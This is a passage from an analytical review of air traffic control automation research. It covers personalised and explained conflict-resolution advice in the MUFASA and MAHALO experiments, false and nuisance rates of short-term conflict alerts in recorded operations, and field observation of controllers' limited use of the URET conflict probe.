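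Controllers' stated preferences also did not match their behaviour, so a designer who wanted to personalise advice could not rely on asking them what they do. Seven controllers consistently sent one particular aircraft behind the other. When the researchers later asked the group how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody chose that solution and four chose the reverse.

Westin later analysed the manual solutions from all the MUFASA experiments and found the same pattern. Controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to turn one aircraft behind another, but not in the direction or size of the turn. Advice has to specify these details, so a recorded solution could match a controller's general strategy and still look wrong.

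**Bias against machines.** The five experienced controllers believed that some of the advice came from another controller and some from software. They accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so acceptance rates could hardly differ between the two sources. The only rejection came when a controller turned down their own solution, which was labelled as the computer's. When asked to compare the sources, the controllers on average rated the human's advice as slightly safer and more like their own, and the software's as riskier. These differences came from three of the controllers, as the other two had no preference on any question.

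Two of the five controllers said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with, so the high acceptance rate doesn't show that they liked all the advice. One commented that there was "no reason to distrust" the suggestions. The researchers had told the controllers that every suggestion was safe, so accepting everything was a sensible way to get through the task.

The nine trainees worked with two versions of the solution-space diagram. One showed which headings were blocked at the aircraft's present speed. The other showed the blocked headings for every possible speed at once, which made it easier to see where the other aircraft was and how to avoid it. If the trainees had been rejecting advice because they did not understand it, they should have accepted more of it with the fuller diagram, but they accepted 13 of 18 suggestions with each version.

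Westin and colleagues concluded that inconsistency could have caused the rejections in the Irish experiment, and that they had too little evidence to blame either of the other factors. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. They did not report whether the least consistent controllers rejected more of their own solutions, which would have been a more direct test. They also suggest that the first experiment may have defined a controller's style incorrectly. If so, the "matching" advice did not match, and the experiment would have understated the effect of advice that truly matched.

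### What the trainees made of the fuller diagram

The trainees also accepted advice that matched their own strategy more often than advice based on a colleague's, by 14 suggestions out of 18 (78%) to 12 out of 18 (67%). Westin and colleagues took this as a replication of the Irish result, but a difference of two suggestions could easily be chance. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) describe it as not significant in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*.

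The experiment mainly tested whether transparency could make up for a poor match. The researchers expected controllers to be more willing to accept an unfamiliar solution if they understood why the software suggested it. In questionnaires, the trainees strongly preferred the fuller diagram for understanding why the system had suggested a solution, although they found it much more cluttered. But with it, they did not accept colleagues' solutions more readily overall, and their median response time to those solutions rose from 10.2 to 13.3 seconds.

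The extra time may have been useful. With the fuller diagram, the trainees' agreement ratings were highest for the solutions that did not match their own, and Westin suggests that the diagram drew attention to options they had not considered. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they would need to be tested in a larger study.

Two features of the design made an effect of transparency hard to find. First, the researchers had derived each trainee's style from conflicts solved with the simpler diagram. Trainees tended to use speed changes more with the fuller diagram, so advice based on their earlier solutions may no longer have matched their style. Second, the fuller diagram explained the traffic better and showed which turns were possible, but it did not explain why the software chose one of them.

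### MAHALO: imitate the controller, or explain?

In MAHALO, a later European project, many of the same researchers studied whether software should imitate controllers or explain itself to them. Westin, Borst and colleagues reported the project's main experiment, with controllers in Italy and Sweden, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022). The participants had much more experience than those at Shannon, averaging 21 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

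Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, working through six problems six times each. The researchers used these solutions to train a neural network. Given a picture of the solution-space diagram for a conflict, the network chose one of 16 labels, each naming an aircraft and a narrow range of turns, such as 11 to 15 degrees to the right.

An earlier experiment by Van Rooijen and colleagues suggested that such a network could learn an individual's style. They trained a separate network for each of 12 novices. These personal networks performed better than networks trained on the whole group's solutions, and they worked best for people who solved conflicts consistently.

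In MAHALO, each controller gave too few solutions for a neural network to learn from reliably, so the researchers worked out each controller's preferences themselves by looking for regularities in the six solutions to each conflict. The experiment therefore tested how controllers respond to personalised advice, but not whether a machine can learn to give it.

Four to six weeks after the manual session, the controllers returned to supervise software that handled routine tasks and suggested a turn whenever it found a conflict. They received three kinds of advice.

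- Personalised advice followed the controller's own pattern.
- Group-average advice came from the neural network, trained on everyone's solutions.
- Optimised advice ignored what controllers had done. It came from an algorithm that treats aircraft as if they repelled one another and were attracted to their destinations. A second program learned by trial and error how early the algorithm should act and how much separation it should aim for.

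Controllers saw each kind of advice at three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, the screen showed only a line for the suggested heading. The middle level added the solution-space diagram, and the highest added a short text giving the distance at which the two aircraft would pass. Each controller completed 18 runs, one for each combination of two conflicts, three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation.

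Published counts of the participants differ. Westin and colleagues say that 34 took part and that they analysed 32. Linköping University, a project partner, gives 36. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give 35 in their abstract and 36 in their text. The training data may explain the differences. The network learned from 1,296 solutions, 720 of them from Italy. At 36 solutions per person, that makes 36 people, 20 of them Italian. The other 16 match the number of Swedes in MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed*. Two Italians therefore probably did the manual session but not the main one, and the researchers then discarded faulty data from two Swedes.

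### Mixed results for personalised advice

| Controllers | Angle between the aircraft | Advice that controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 68 degrees | Optimised, ahead of the other two |
| Italy | 134 degrees | No overall difference |
| Sweden | 68 degrees | Personalised and optimised, ahead of group-average |
| Sweden | 134 degrees | Personalised and group-average, ahead of optimised |

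Personalised advice did well in Sweden, but controllers did not agree with it significantly more than with both alternatives in any of the four cases. Westin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project summary in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, more accurately describes the effect as not "in a uniform direction".

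The result from the first Italian conflict appears to contradict the hypothesis, because controllers preferred the optimised advice to the personalised advice. But they also rated the optimised advice as closer to what they would have done. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much, so six solutions were weak evidence of a personal style. If the personalised advice did not resemble a controller's real preference, its failure is weak evidence about advice that does. The similarity ratings can't show whether it did, because people who like a suggestion may persuade themselves that they would have thought of it.

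In Italy, the optimised advice came early and had a target separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles, depending on the conflict. In Sweden, it came much later and the target was more than 10 miles. At the start of the earlier example, aircraft A would need to turn right by 2.6 degrees for a target of 6.6 miles and by 5.4 degrees for 10.7 miles. Swedish controllers often adjusted the optimised turn before accepting it.

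This led the researchers to look at separation distance as a personal preference. They split the controllers in each country in half by how close their usual distance was to the optimised advice's target. The closer half generally responded better. For example, in the second Italian conflict with the full explanation, the median controller in the closer half left the planned distance unchanged, while the median controller in the other half changed it by 2.6 miles.

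Separation distance is a plausible setting to personalise because it is a single number that software can easily adjust, but the evidence for doing so is still weak. Seven measures, four conflicts and three levels of explanation allow 84 comparisons between the two halves of the controllers. Eleven were statistically significant, and in one of those the half further from the software's distance agreed with the advice more. Chance would produce about four significant results if the comparisons were independent. The researchers also chose this way of dividing the controllers after noticing a pattern in the data, so a new experiment should test whether the pattern holds.

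### Explanations that lower acceptance

Fuller explanations had no significant overall effect on whether the MAHALO controllers accepted advice, and if anything acceptance fell. In the second Italian conflict, controllers agreed more with the group-average advice as the explanation became fuller, but less with the personalised and optimised advice.

Westin and colleagues think the explanations made it easier for controllers to notice when the advice didn't match their own strategy. A line on the screen doesn't give the distance at which the aircraft will pass each other. When the text gives that distance as 10.7 miles, a controller who normally aims for 7 can see that the turn is larger than necessary and reduce it.

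CORDIS argues that transparency should raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of bad advice, so a fall in acceptance may mean that an explanation is working. Testing this requires both kinds of advice. In the MUFASA experiments every suggestion solved the conflict, and the MAHALO advice differed mainly in style and margin. These studies can show whether explanations make controllers more likely to accept advice, but not whether they help controllers catch a dangerous suggestion, which is the stronger reason for providing explanations.

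Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that explanations are most useful when the software's advice differs from what the controller prefers, and that advice matching the controller's preference needs little explanation. They suggest that a controller in a hurry may want to know only the planned separation distance. Giving little explanation for matching advice is risky, because a controller who sees a familiar solution without its reasons has no prompt to look for an error in it.

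### Copying mistakes

Personalised advice could repeat a controller's bad habits, and a second opinion is useful because it may differ from the first. Suppose the controller and the software each choose an unsafe plan in one conflict in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both plans will be unsafe in only one conflict in a million. If the software copies the controller, both will be unsafe in one conflict in 1,000, and each time the controller will see the unsafe plan recommended.

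Designers could reduce this danger by running a trial plan on each imitated solution before the controller sees it. This would remove manoeuvres that lead to a predicted conflict, but it might miss solutions that rely on a later instruction to keep aircraft apart, a habit NATS trains controllers to avoid.

Westin and colleagues largely accept the objection. They agree that imitation will sometimes reproduce human errors, and they claim benefits only for acceptance and trust. They propose that the software imitate the controller closely when a centre introduces it, then gradually offer better solutions as trust grows. Westin also warns, on ethical grounds, that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform.

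That warning also applies to the proposal for a gradual change. Controllers would come to trust the software while its advice matched their own ideas, which gives them no evidence about the quality of its later advice. By Lee and See's standard, that trust would not match the software's ability. These experiments also did not test the proposal, because none followed controllers long enough to see whether they still accept the advice once it begins to differ from their own strategy.

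In the later reply, which is more cautious, Cocchioni and colleagues say that future systems should look for the best solution rather than only mimic controllers. The systems should adjust that solution to the controller's preferences where that is safe and sensible, and explain any departure from them. Designers should also measure how personalised advice affects the performance of the whole system. An adjustable separation distance would fit this approach, because the software could choose the manoeuvre while keeping to the controller's usual margin.

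Even this personalised advice would have drawbacks. Radar and planning controllers work in pairs and hand sectors over to colleagues, so they need to anticipate one another's decisions. Westin points out that training in such workplaces tries to make working styles more alike, whereas personalised software would preserve the differences. Advice can also change the style it is supposed to follow. CORDIS notes that every MAHALO suggestion moved only one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly, and that comparing a suggestion with their own plan takes controllers extra work.

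The MUFASA and MAHALO results don't show how matching advice to the controller's own strategy affects safety. The Irish controllers responded a second faster to their own solutions, perhaps because they understood them sooner or checked them less. An experiment could test which explanation is right by including a few unsafe suggestions, some in the controller's usual style and some not, and counting how many of each the controller accepted.

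More recent work has moved back from imitating individual controllers to imitating controllers in general. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the European AWARE project that follows the reasoning of expert controllers. Like a controller, it monitors pairs of aircraft that will pass within 10 miles of each other as well as those that will lose separation. It also takes account of what each aircraft is doing, so it should not tell an aircraft to climb if that aircraft is due to be descending when the two meet. The paper's example scenario shows what the tool calculates, but not whether controllers would accept the results.

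The AWARE tool also allows for slow responses. It tests each manoeuvre with the aircraft starting immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds, and marks it conflict-free only if all three versions are. The 30-second limit would cover the average delay in the FAA's tests of the early 1990s, when controllers gave instructions by voice, but not the slow cases of 40 to 49 seconds. Pérez-Castán and colleagues made the limit adjustable, and a centre that relies on voice instructions would probably need to raise it.

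## Recorded responses to conflict alerts in working control centres

Control centres routinely record radar tracks, alerts and radio calls, so researchers can study how controllers responded to alerts during normal operations. Most of this research concerns the short-term conflict alert. It is relevant to the cry-wolf effect, the prediction from laboratory work that frequent false alerts make people less likely to comply even with true ones.

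### Inferring a response from a radar track

Suppose a short-term alert appears two minutes before aircraft A and B reach their closest approach. The radar recording shows that A began turning 20 degrees to the right 30 seconds after the alert, and that the two aircraft passed 5.7 miles apart. A researcher extends A's old path in a straight line and finds that they would have passed 2.8 miles apart without the turn. The researcher therefore classifies the alert as true and records a response after 30 seconds.

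A turn that first shows on radar 30 seconds after an alert may come from an instruction that the controller began giving before the alert. The radio call took about 11 seconds on average in the recordings that Cardosi and colleagues used. *Performance and safety Aspects of Short-term Conflict Alert*, a 2010 study for EUROCONTROL by Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud, found that pilots in European incidents then took around 10 seconds to start the manoeuvre. American en route radar updated each position every 12 seconds, so the three delays can add up to 33 seconds.

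Aircraft A's planned route may also have included a right turn at that point. In that case the alert was false and nobody responded to it, but a researcher who extends the old path in a straight line will conclude that the alert was correct and that the turn was a response to it.

A controller may respond to an alert by telling each pilot about the other aircraft without changing either path, or by looking at the pair and correctly deciding to do nothing. In both cases, the radar tracks look the same as if the controller had not noticed the alert.

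### Five American centres

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks surrounding 497 alerts at five American centres. For each alert, they noted whether it was true, whether and how soon an aircraft changed path afterwards, and whether the aircraft lost separation. They classed 47% of the alerts as false. The journal version, published the same year, covers 495 alerts and gives the share as 45%, ranging from 28% to 58% across the centres.

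Wickens and colleagues found no sign of a cry-wolf effect in controllers' responses to true alerts. Centres with more false alerts did not have more non-responses to true alerts, slower responses to them or more losses of separation. The journal version reports more non-responses overall at these centres, but that would happen even if false alerts had no effect on controllers. If controllers everywhere acted on 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, a centre where 28% of alerts are false would have no response to 37% of its alerts, and a centre where 58% are false would have no response to 55%. Only the responses to true alerts can therefore reveal a cry-wolf effect. The researchers also found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared.

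### Controllers who act before the alert

The FAA study by Allendoerfer and colleagues gives more detail on this anticipation because it used voice recordings. FAA managers had asked for the study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, when controllers seemed not to respond properly to alerts. Analysts listened to the five minutes before and after each alert, and counted any message to a pilot or another controller that addressed the situation as a response. Wickens commented on the analysis, and both studies covered five en route centres, so their data may overlap.

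The sample had 231 conflict alerts from en route centres and 376 from terminal facilities, which control traffic around airports. Controllers responded to 38% of the en route alerts and 56% of the terminal ones. Of the 394 aircraft that received a response, 67% received it before the alert. The median time before the alert for these early responses was about 85 seconds for most control instructions and 95 seconds for traffic advisories, in which the controller tells a pilot about another aircraft.

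Controllers gave advisories to 91% of the 394 aircraft but control instructions to only 32%. A researcher with only radar tracks would probably have missed most of these responses. The share missed might be smaller at en route facilities, since the figures combine en route and terminal facilities and most of the alerts that received a response were at terminal facilities.

The voice recordings may also overstate how often controllers anticipated conflicts. Of the 125 aircraft that received a control instruction, only 18 received one clearly meant to resolve the conflict. The other 107 instructions could have been routine climbs, descents or turns that happened to remove it. The advisories are better evidence, because a controller who describes the other aircraft to a pilot has evidently noticed it.

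When the first response came after the alert, it was usually slow. The median delay was 78 seconds for advisories and 88 seconds for the larger group of control instructions, which might have been routine. Allendoerfer and colleagues infer that controllers typically waited to see how the situation developed. The first response after an alert included an instruction clearly aimed at the conflict in only three cases, with a median delay of 4 seconds. The recordings therefore contain very few examples of an alert serving its purpose of showing a controller an unnoticed conflict in time to turn an aircraft away.

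### How non-responses became a nuisance rate

*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a shorter paper by the same team, estimated that 62% of en route conflict alerts and 44% of terminal ones were unnecessary. These are the shares that received no response in the longer FAA report. The team reasoned that an alert had not been needed if the controller did nothing and the aircraft kept their separation. In addition, 31% of en route alerts lasted no more than 12 seconds, too short for a response to have ended them.

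The longer report also gives a higher estimate, which adds the alerts that came after the controller had already acted. For en route alerts, this is 62% plus two-thirds of the remaining 38%, or about 87%. The same calculation gives 81% for terminal alerts.

These rates come from traffic that was unusually likely to trigger alerts. The researchers chose the sectors and hours with the most alerts, and about half the en route aircraft were military flights, training flights or others with special arrangements. Two centres, Atlanta and Los Angeles, supplied 70% of the en route alerts.

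The method also can't test for a cry-wolf effect, because it treats any alert without a response as unnecessary. If a controller ignored a true alert and the pilots avoided each other, the researchers would have counted the alert as a nuisance. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Detection Tool for Terminal Area*, Verma, Tang and colleagues (2013) similarly take the 56% response rate at terminal facilities as a sign of many false or nuisance alerts, but a low response rate could equally mean that controllers had started ignoring alerts.

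Allendoerfer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nuisance alerts make controllers less sensitive to real ones, and they recommend making the reduction of nuisance alerts a priority. They base this conclusion on research in other fields, such as hospitals, and accept that their own data don't show the effect on performance. Wickens and colleagues looked for the effect directly, so their result is better evidence about en route controllers. Reducing nuisance alerts is still worthwhile because each one may interrupt other work.

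The FAA report also questions whether the alerts help much. It compares the share of alerts that were unnecessary, 80% or more, with Wickens and Dixon's 70% threshold for a useful aid. But that threshold is for a measure that includes the times when an aid correctly gives no alert, and an alert about a real conflict that the controller has already resolved isn't a detection error.

None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the larger FAA sample led to a reported loss of separation through a controller's error. This suggests that such losses are not common, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate of about one in 500 alerts. The Atlanta centre alone had 4,911 alerts in 14 busy hours, so at that rate it would have had about nine losses of separation.

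### Where most alerts are false

Later measurements found much higher shares of false alerts. In *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace*, Tang replayed a day of traffic, recorded at the Dallas/Fort Worth terminal facility in July 2014, through a NASA prototype. The first run projected each aircraft's track from its current motion, much as Conflict Alert does, and the second included planned turns and altitude restrictions. Tang treated an alert as false if the conflict appeared only in the first run, and checked this against the aircraft's actual paths.

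Conflict Alert had given 39 alerts for pairs of aircraft that included traffic at the two main airports. In 26 of them, the conflict disappeared once the prototype included the planned path. Twelve of these involved aircraft about to turn onto final approach, and 14 involved aircraft due to comply with an altitude restriction. Tang counted all 26 as false, along with five alerts that did not meet the prototype's criteria and two between aircraft flying visually where controllers do not issue such alerts. Tang therefore counted 33 of the 39 alerts as false, or 85% (±11 percentage points).

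The 26 alerts also show how easily a planned turn could be mistaken for a response to an alert. If an aircraft turns onto its final approach just after an alert, it would look on the radar as if a controller had turned it away from the conflict. Such an alert is false only if the pilot makes the planned turn. Pilots can forget, so a controller who learns to dismiss all such alerts takes a small risk each time.

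The highest rate of false alerts comes from a centre in West Africa. For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 short-term alerts that the centre recorded from January to November 2023 and judged 313 of them false. The paper gives the rate as 99.9% in one place and 99.99% in another, but 313 of 315 is 99.4%.

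Most of these alerts had a technical cause. The system combined radar with the positions that aircraft broadcast, and when the two did not line up, it displayed one aircraft as two. In 229 cases, the software predicted a conflict between an aircraft and its duplicate. Another 29 alerts involved only false positions.

The remaining 57 alerts involved two real aircraft, and the reviewers judged 55 of them false. Diack and colleagues attribute these first to the system's configuration and later to controllers, who sometimes deleted an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left the airspace. In one example, this set off an alert for two aircraft that were correctly separated by 1,000 feet. Controllers knew that deleting records early could cause alerts, and probably kept doing it because it left them fewer flights to manage.

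The false-alert rate for these 57 alerts may be too high. The reviewers counted an alert as true only if the aircraft were closer than the separation minimum, so they would have counted a valid warning as false if the controller acted on it in time. This can't affect the 258 alerts caused by duplicate positions, which alone are 82% of the total.

| Source | Alerts | Share false or unnecessary | What counted |
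|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | 497, US en route | 47% | False alerts, judged from radar tracks |
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | 231, US en route | 62% | No response and no reported loss of separation |
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | 376, US terminal | 44% | The same |
| Tang | 39, one US terminal facility | 85% | Mostly conflicts that the planned path would have avoided |
| Diack and colleagues | 315, West African upper airspace | 99% | Fewer than two real aircraft, or no breach of the minimum |

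The West African recordings included only two true alerts, and the paper doesn't describe how controllers responded to them. Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said they usually analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they simply inhibited alerts because there were so many. Nineteen of the 26 said that false alerts increased their workload.

If seven of 26 controllers inhibit alerts without checking them, this is the kind of disuse that laboratory research predicts. However, the controllers were describing how they handle false alerts, and an aircraft with two labels is easy to recognise. They may dismiss duplicates at once but still look carefully at an alert between two real aircraft. They also had a conflict probe, which Diack and colleagues describe as accurate, so they could find most conflicts without the short-term alert.

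The share of false alerts may affect controllers more than the number. The West African centre had about one alert a day, while Atlanta had about 350 an hour at its busiest times. Yet some of the West African controllers thought alerts came too often to be worth checking.

### Why the laboratory effect did not appear

One explanation is that controllers usually find conflicts themselves, so distrust of the alerts rarely affects what they do. According to the FAA's figures, controllers first responded after the alert in only about one in eight en route cases. If controllers anticipate two-thirds of true alerts, and frequent false alerts lead them to ignore a quarter of the rest, they would ignore about 8% of all true alerts for this reason. Wickens and colleagues had about 50 true alerts per centre, so the effect would be about four alerts at each, which chance variation could easily hide.

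European incident records better represent the cases in which the controller needs the alert. Aveneau and colleagues analysed 180 occurrences that triggered a short-term alert, a cockpit advisory or both. The occurrences came from French, Swiss and German control centres and from public reports in five other countries. Controllers did not react to 14% of the short-term alerts. When they did react, they gave their first instruction about 10 seconds after the alert on average, and only a small proportion of first instructions came before it.

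The sample favours serious incidents, so it probably contains fewer anticipated conflicts and more missed alerts than normal traffic. Controllers may also have been right not to react in some cases, because they must not interfere once a pilot reports following a cockpit advisory. Aveneau and colleagues do not compare centres by their false alert rates, so it is unclear from the 14% figure whether false alerts were to blame. Accident investigations, such as the one into the 2025 collision near Washington, which was preceded by an alert, are even more skewed towards failures.

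The laboratory and field results on delay may be consistent. With about the same share of false alerts as at the five centres, the students tested by Dixon and colleagues were only 1.3 seconds slower, and Wickens and Colcombe found a delay no larger than that. Radar positions that update every 12 seconds are too coarse to show such a small difference reliably.

The en route alerts in the European incidents came on average only 26 seconds before the loss of separation. With 10 seconds allowed for the controller and 10 for the pilot, about 6 remained for the aircraft to move apart. A delay of 1.3 seconds would use about a fifth of that time, though it would hardly matter if the controller had two minutes.

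Controllers may also keep responding because an alert takes little effort to check. The students tested by Dixon and colleagues had to neglect another task to check an alert, whereas Conflict Alert marks the two aircraft on the radar display, where the controller is already looking. The effort of checking would also help explain why controllers disregarded many of URET's medium-term alerts, which took more work to check. Wickens and colleagues could not test this explanation, because the alert presumably took about the same effort to check at all five centres.

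Five centres are also too few for a convincing comparison, because a correlation between their false alert rates and response rates would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. None of the centres had a reliable alert. If controllers lose trust after the first few false alerts, the effect would be just as strong where 28% are false as where 58% are, and comparing the centres would not reveal it. The result also may not apply where 85% or 99% of alerts are false.

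Recordings also omit the strongest reaction to false alerts, which is to turn the alert off. Verma and colleagues write that American terminal facilities often inhibit Conflict Alert or make it less sensitive because it gives so many false alerts. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA, 2025) reports that some service providers have deactivated their safety systems completely because of nuisance alerts.

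A better test would follow the same controllers before and after their centre corrected a major cause of false alerts. Aligning the West African centre's two sources of position data could remove about four-fifths of its alerts, but the centre has too few true alerts for this test. It had two in 11 months, and at that rate researchers would need about 23 years to collect 50.

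## Field observation of a conflict probe in US control centres

Recordings show little about how controllers use a conflict probe, because they don't capture a controller reading an alert. Researchers have to sit beside controllers and watch, as they did in the United States with the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET).

### A tool whose purpose changed

In January 1995 the FAA asked the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to develop a conflict probe. Earlier research programmes had aimed at software that would find and resolve conflicts with little human involvement. The prototype that MITRE installed at the Indianapolis centre a year later did much less. *Assessing URET Benefits for Airspace Users* (Bolic and Hansen, 2002) reports that it displayed conflicts only on request. A third person operated it next to the two controllers, and for the first two months the trial's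 rules barred that person from telling them about the conflicts it found.

Controllers wanted the software to check all traffic continuously, and MITRE added this in May 1996. Later that year MITRE made the software delay alerts about unlikely conflicts, many of which disappear as the predictions improve. The delay cut nuisance alerts by about a third, according to *Functional Performance Assessment of the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET)* (Rozen, 2001). The Memphis centre received the prototype in June 1997, and by November both centres were using it for several hours a day.

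Two later changes matter for judging the tool's benefits. In July 1999 MITRE added a link that let controllers send a new route from URET to the centre's main computer with one click. In February 2000 both centres began running URET at every sector for 22 hours a day. The FAA planned to add five neighbouring centres by the end of 2002 and later extended the tool to the rest of the country.

MITRE and the FAA intended URET to help the planning controller find conflicts early and test pilots' requests. In early 2004, Corker and colleagues interviewed 21 people from the FAA and MITRE about how this plan had developed. One recalled that planning controllers at Indianapolis had been too busy with paper strips to do any strategic planning. MITRE therefore added an electronic flight list to free some of their time. The same person said that nobody had intended the list to replace the strips.

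Another interviewee said that the FAA had been trying to replace paper strips since the early 1970s, and had wanted both an electronic list and conflict prediction from the start. Whether controllers later used URET "as intended" therefore depends partly on whose account is right. A controller who reads the list and ignores the alerts is misusing the tool if its main purpose was to predict conflicts, but using it well if its main purpose was to replace paper.

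### Immunity and payments

Before URET went into wider service, the controllers' union negotiated agreements with the FAA. Controllers received limited immunity for losses of separation during the introduction, and the FAA offered payments for bringing the tool into service on time. Corker and colleagues interpret these terms as a way for controllers to put off judging the tool's usefulness until they had used the finished version, while protecting themselves from any side effects.

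Corker and colleagues think the controllers had reason to be cautious, because the FAA had put great effort into building the system correctly and little into asking whether planning so far ahead was part of a controller's work. One interviewee had tested the software against about 600 general requirements and 3,000 detailed ones. The training that Corker and colleagues attended taught controllers how to operate the tool but not how to fit it into their work.

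The payments also make the spread of URET weak evidence that controllers valued its predictions. They rewarded a centre's staff for getting the tool installed and switched on on time, but gave individual controllers no particular reason to open an alert.

### Eight alerts in 48 hours

In 2004 Corker and colleagues visited the Cleveland, Kansas City, Washington and Indianapolis centres. They watched 192 controllers in 18 sectors for just over 48 hours. These included high-altitude, departure and descent sectors. Some sessions took place in bad weather, and traffic ranged from 12 to 68 aircraft an hour, with an average of 26.

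| Event | Number in 48 hours | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| URET gave an alert | About 380 to 1,150 | 8 to 24 an hour |
| A controller opened an alert to examine it | 8 | One every 6 hours |
| A controller checked a route without prompting | 24 | One every 2 hours |
| A controller entered a clearance but had not given it to the pilot | 3 | One every 16 hours |

The alert totals in the first row are the hourly rate multiplied by 48. By these totals, controllers opened 0.7% to 2.1% of the alerts. Because the count is so small, chance alone could have produced anything from about three to 16 openings if the true rate were eight. Even 16 would be only 4% of the lowest estimate of total alerts.

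The percentage probably understates how often controllers used the alerts, because the observers could count only clicks. A planner might see a red number beside a flight and find the problem on the radar without clicking. However, a glance at the list gave planners limited information, because it did not show which two aircraft were in conflict.

Leaving an alert unopened can also be correct procedure. In later tests of the agency's probe, FAA engineers found that at least 10% of alerts were true. If that also held during these 48 hours, URET gave at least 38 true alerts. Controllers opened at most eight of these. They presumably found most of the others by watching the radar, as they usually did with conflicts that set off the short-term alert.

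The low number of route checks is harder to explain in this way, because URET was named for its function of checking pilots' requests. At 26 aircraft an hour, about 1,250 aircraft passed through the sectors during the observations, so controllers made one check for every 52 aircraft. Corker and colleagues left out checks they had asked controllers to demonstrate, but the presence of an observer interested in the tool may still have encouraged its use.

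The observations are better evidence about the group than about any individual. If the observers watched one sector at a time, they saw each controller for an average of 15 minutes alone or 30 minutes in a pair. A controller who used the tool to check one route per shift would probably have appeared not to use it at all.

### Alerts about paths nobody meant to fly

Controllers told Corker and colleagues that false alerts were the main reason they paid so little attention to URET. The problem was worst in sectors where many aircraft were climbing or descending. It also got worse as traffic increased, because controllers in busy sectors turn more aircraft onto temporary headings and do not always enter these changes in the computer.

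Suppose the radar controller turns aircraft A 20 degrees right to pass behind another flight, planning to send it back to its route after three minutes, when it will be 8 miles off that route. URET compares each aircraft's radar track with its predicted path, and when they differ too much, it builds a new path from the aircraft's position, speed and course. If a third aircraft, C, will cross that new path in 12 minutes, the planner may get an alert about A and C. The radar controller knows that A will turn back long before then, but has not entered the turn.

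Corker and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle in which more traffic leads to more temporary headings, more false alerts and less use of the probe. A controller who has stopped reading the alerts probably also has less reason to type in the headings that would make them accurate. The evidence for the circle comes from what controllers said and how the software works, since Corker and colleagues did not count false alerts at different levels of traffic.

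Corker and colleagues cite earlier research that found more losses of separation in sectors with many altitude changes. Controllers trusted the probe's alerts least in those same sectors, so they may lose its help when they most need it.

The opposite mismatch, in which a controller enters a clearance but does not tell the pilot, is rarer and more dangerous. URET let the radar controller enter a change to an aircraft's height, speed or heading by scrolling through a menu on the radar display. Closing the menu sent the change to the main computer, which could make the controller think the pilot had received it too. The designers were probably planning for future data links, but in 2004 the controller still had to give the instruction by radio.

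On three occasions, the observer saw a controller make such an entry without having told the pilot. If the controller entered a descent for aircraft B and was then interrupted, URET would predict that B would pass safely below A and remove the alert while B was still flying level towards the crossing point. The alert should return once radar showed that B had not descended, but the controller would have lost some of the warning time. A planning controller could not easily catch the mistake, because the entry looked the same as one the pilot had already acknowledged.

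Some controllers were also cautious because of liability, and doubted URET even when it showed a plan as free of conflict. One explained, "I'm the one that gets the deal", where "deal" is controllers' slang for a loss of separation. Their caution makes sense, since the controller remains responsible for separation.

### One controller instead of two

The electronic list removed much of the work of printing, sorting and marking paper strips. MITRE had hoped this would give planning controllers time to plan. Corker and colleagues found that it often allowed a centre to manage without a planning controller. They saw fewer two-person sectors than they had expected, and saw controllers continue to work alone in heavier traffic than expected. They never saw a controller working alone check a route with URET.

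This may be their most important finding, because better predictions would not solve the problem. A controller who is separating aircraft, talking to pilots and coordinating with other sectors has little time to look 15 minutes ahead. All 24 route checks must have come from sectors with at least two controllers, so the rate in those sectors was higher than one every two hours. For example, if half the observation time was in those sectors, the rate there was one an hour.

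Staffing and false alerts may also reinforce each other. Centres tend to add a second controller when a sector gets busy, which is also when temporary headings make URET's alerts least reliable. In quieter periods the predictions are better, but there may be no planning controller to read them.

The evidence that URET caused the change in staffing is limited. Corker and colleagues compared what they saw with their expectations and gave no staffing figures from before the tool arrived. A shortage of controllers or a change in local policy could have had the same effect. But URET is a plausible cause, since handling strips was a large part of the planner's job. Two years earlier, Bolic and Hansen had found little evidence that URET let controllers handle more traffic. A centre may instead have used the gain in productivity to handle the same traffic with fewer people.

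It's also unclear whether working alone made control less safe. Among the losses of separation that official reports blamed on URET, Corker and colleagues found that errors were more likely with one controller in the sector than with two, with an R² of 0.33. They also give an R² of −0.69 for the relation between errors and the number of aircraft, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. Both figures are probably ordinary correlations. If so, staffing would explain about 11% of the variation, and the relation with traffic, which they call slight, would be much stronger.

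### Differences between teams and centres

Some centres taught little more than which buttons to press, while others trained controllers to use URET for planning. Training sometimes also differed between areas of the same centre. Corker and colleagues concluded that controllers had very different ideas of what the tool was for, and that use of the route checks varied with the individual, the centre and the traffic.

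Bolic and Hansen (2005), in *Automation adoption and adaptation*, came to a similar view by interviewing experts. They found that the use of URET varied between teams and between centres, and often differed from what its designers had intended. Interviews can't replace a count of how often controllers opened alerts, but these findings make it less likely that the four centres Corker and colleagues visited were unusual.

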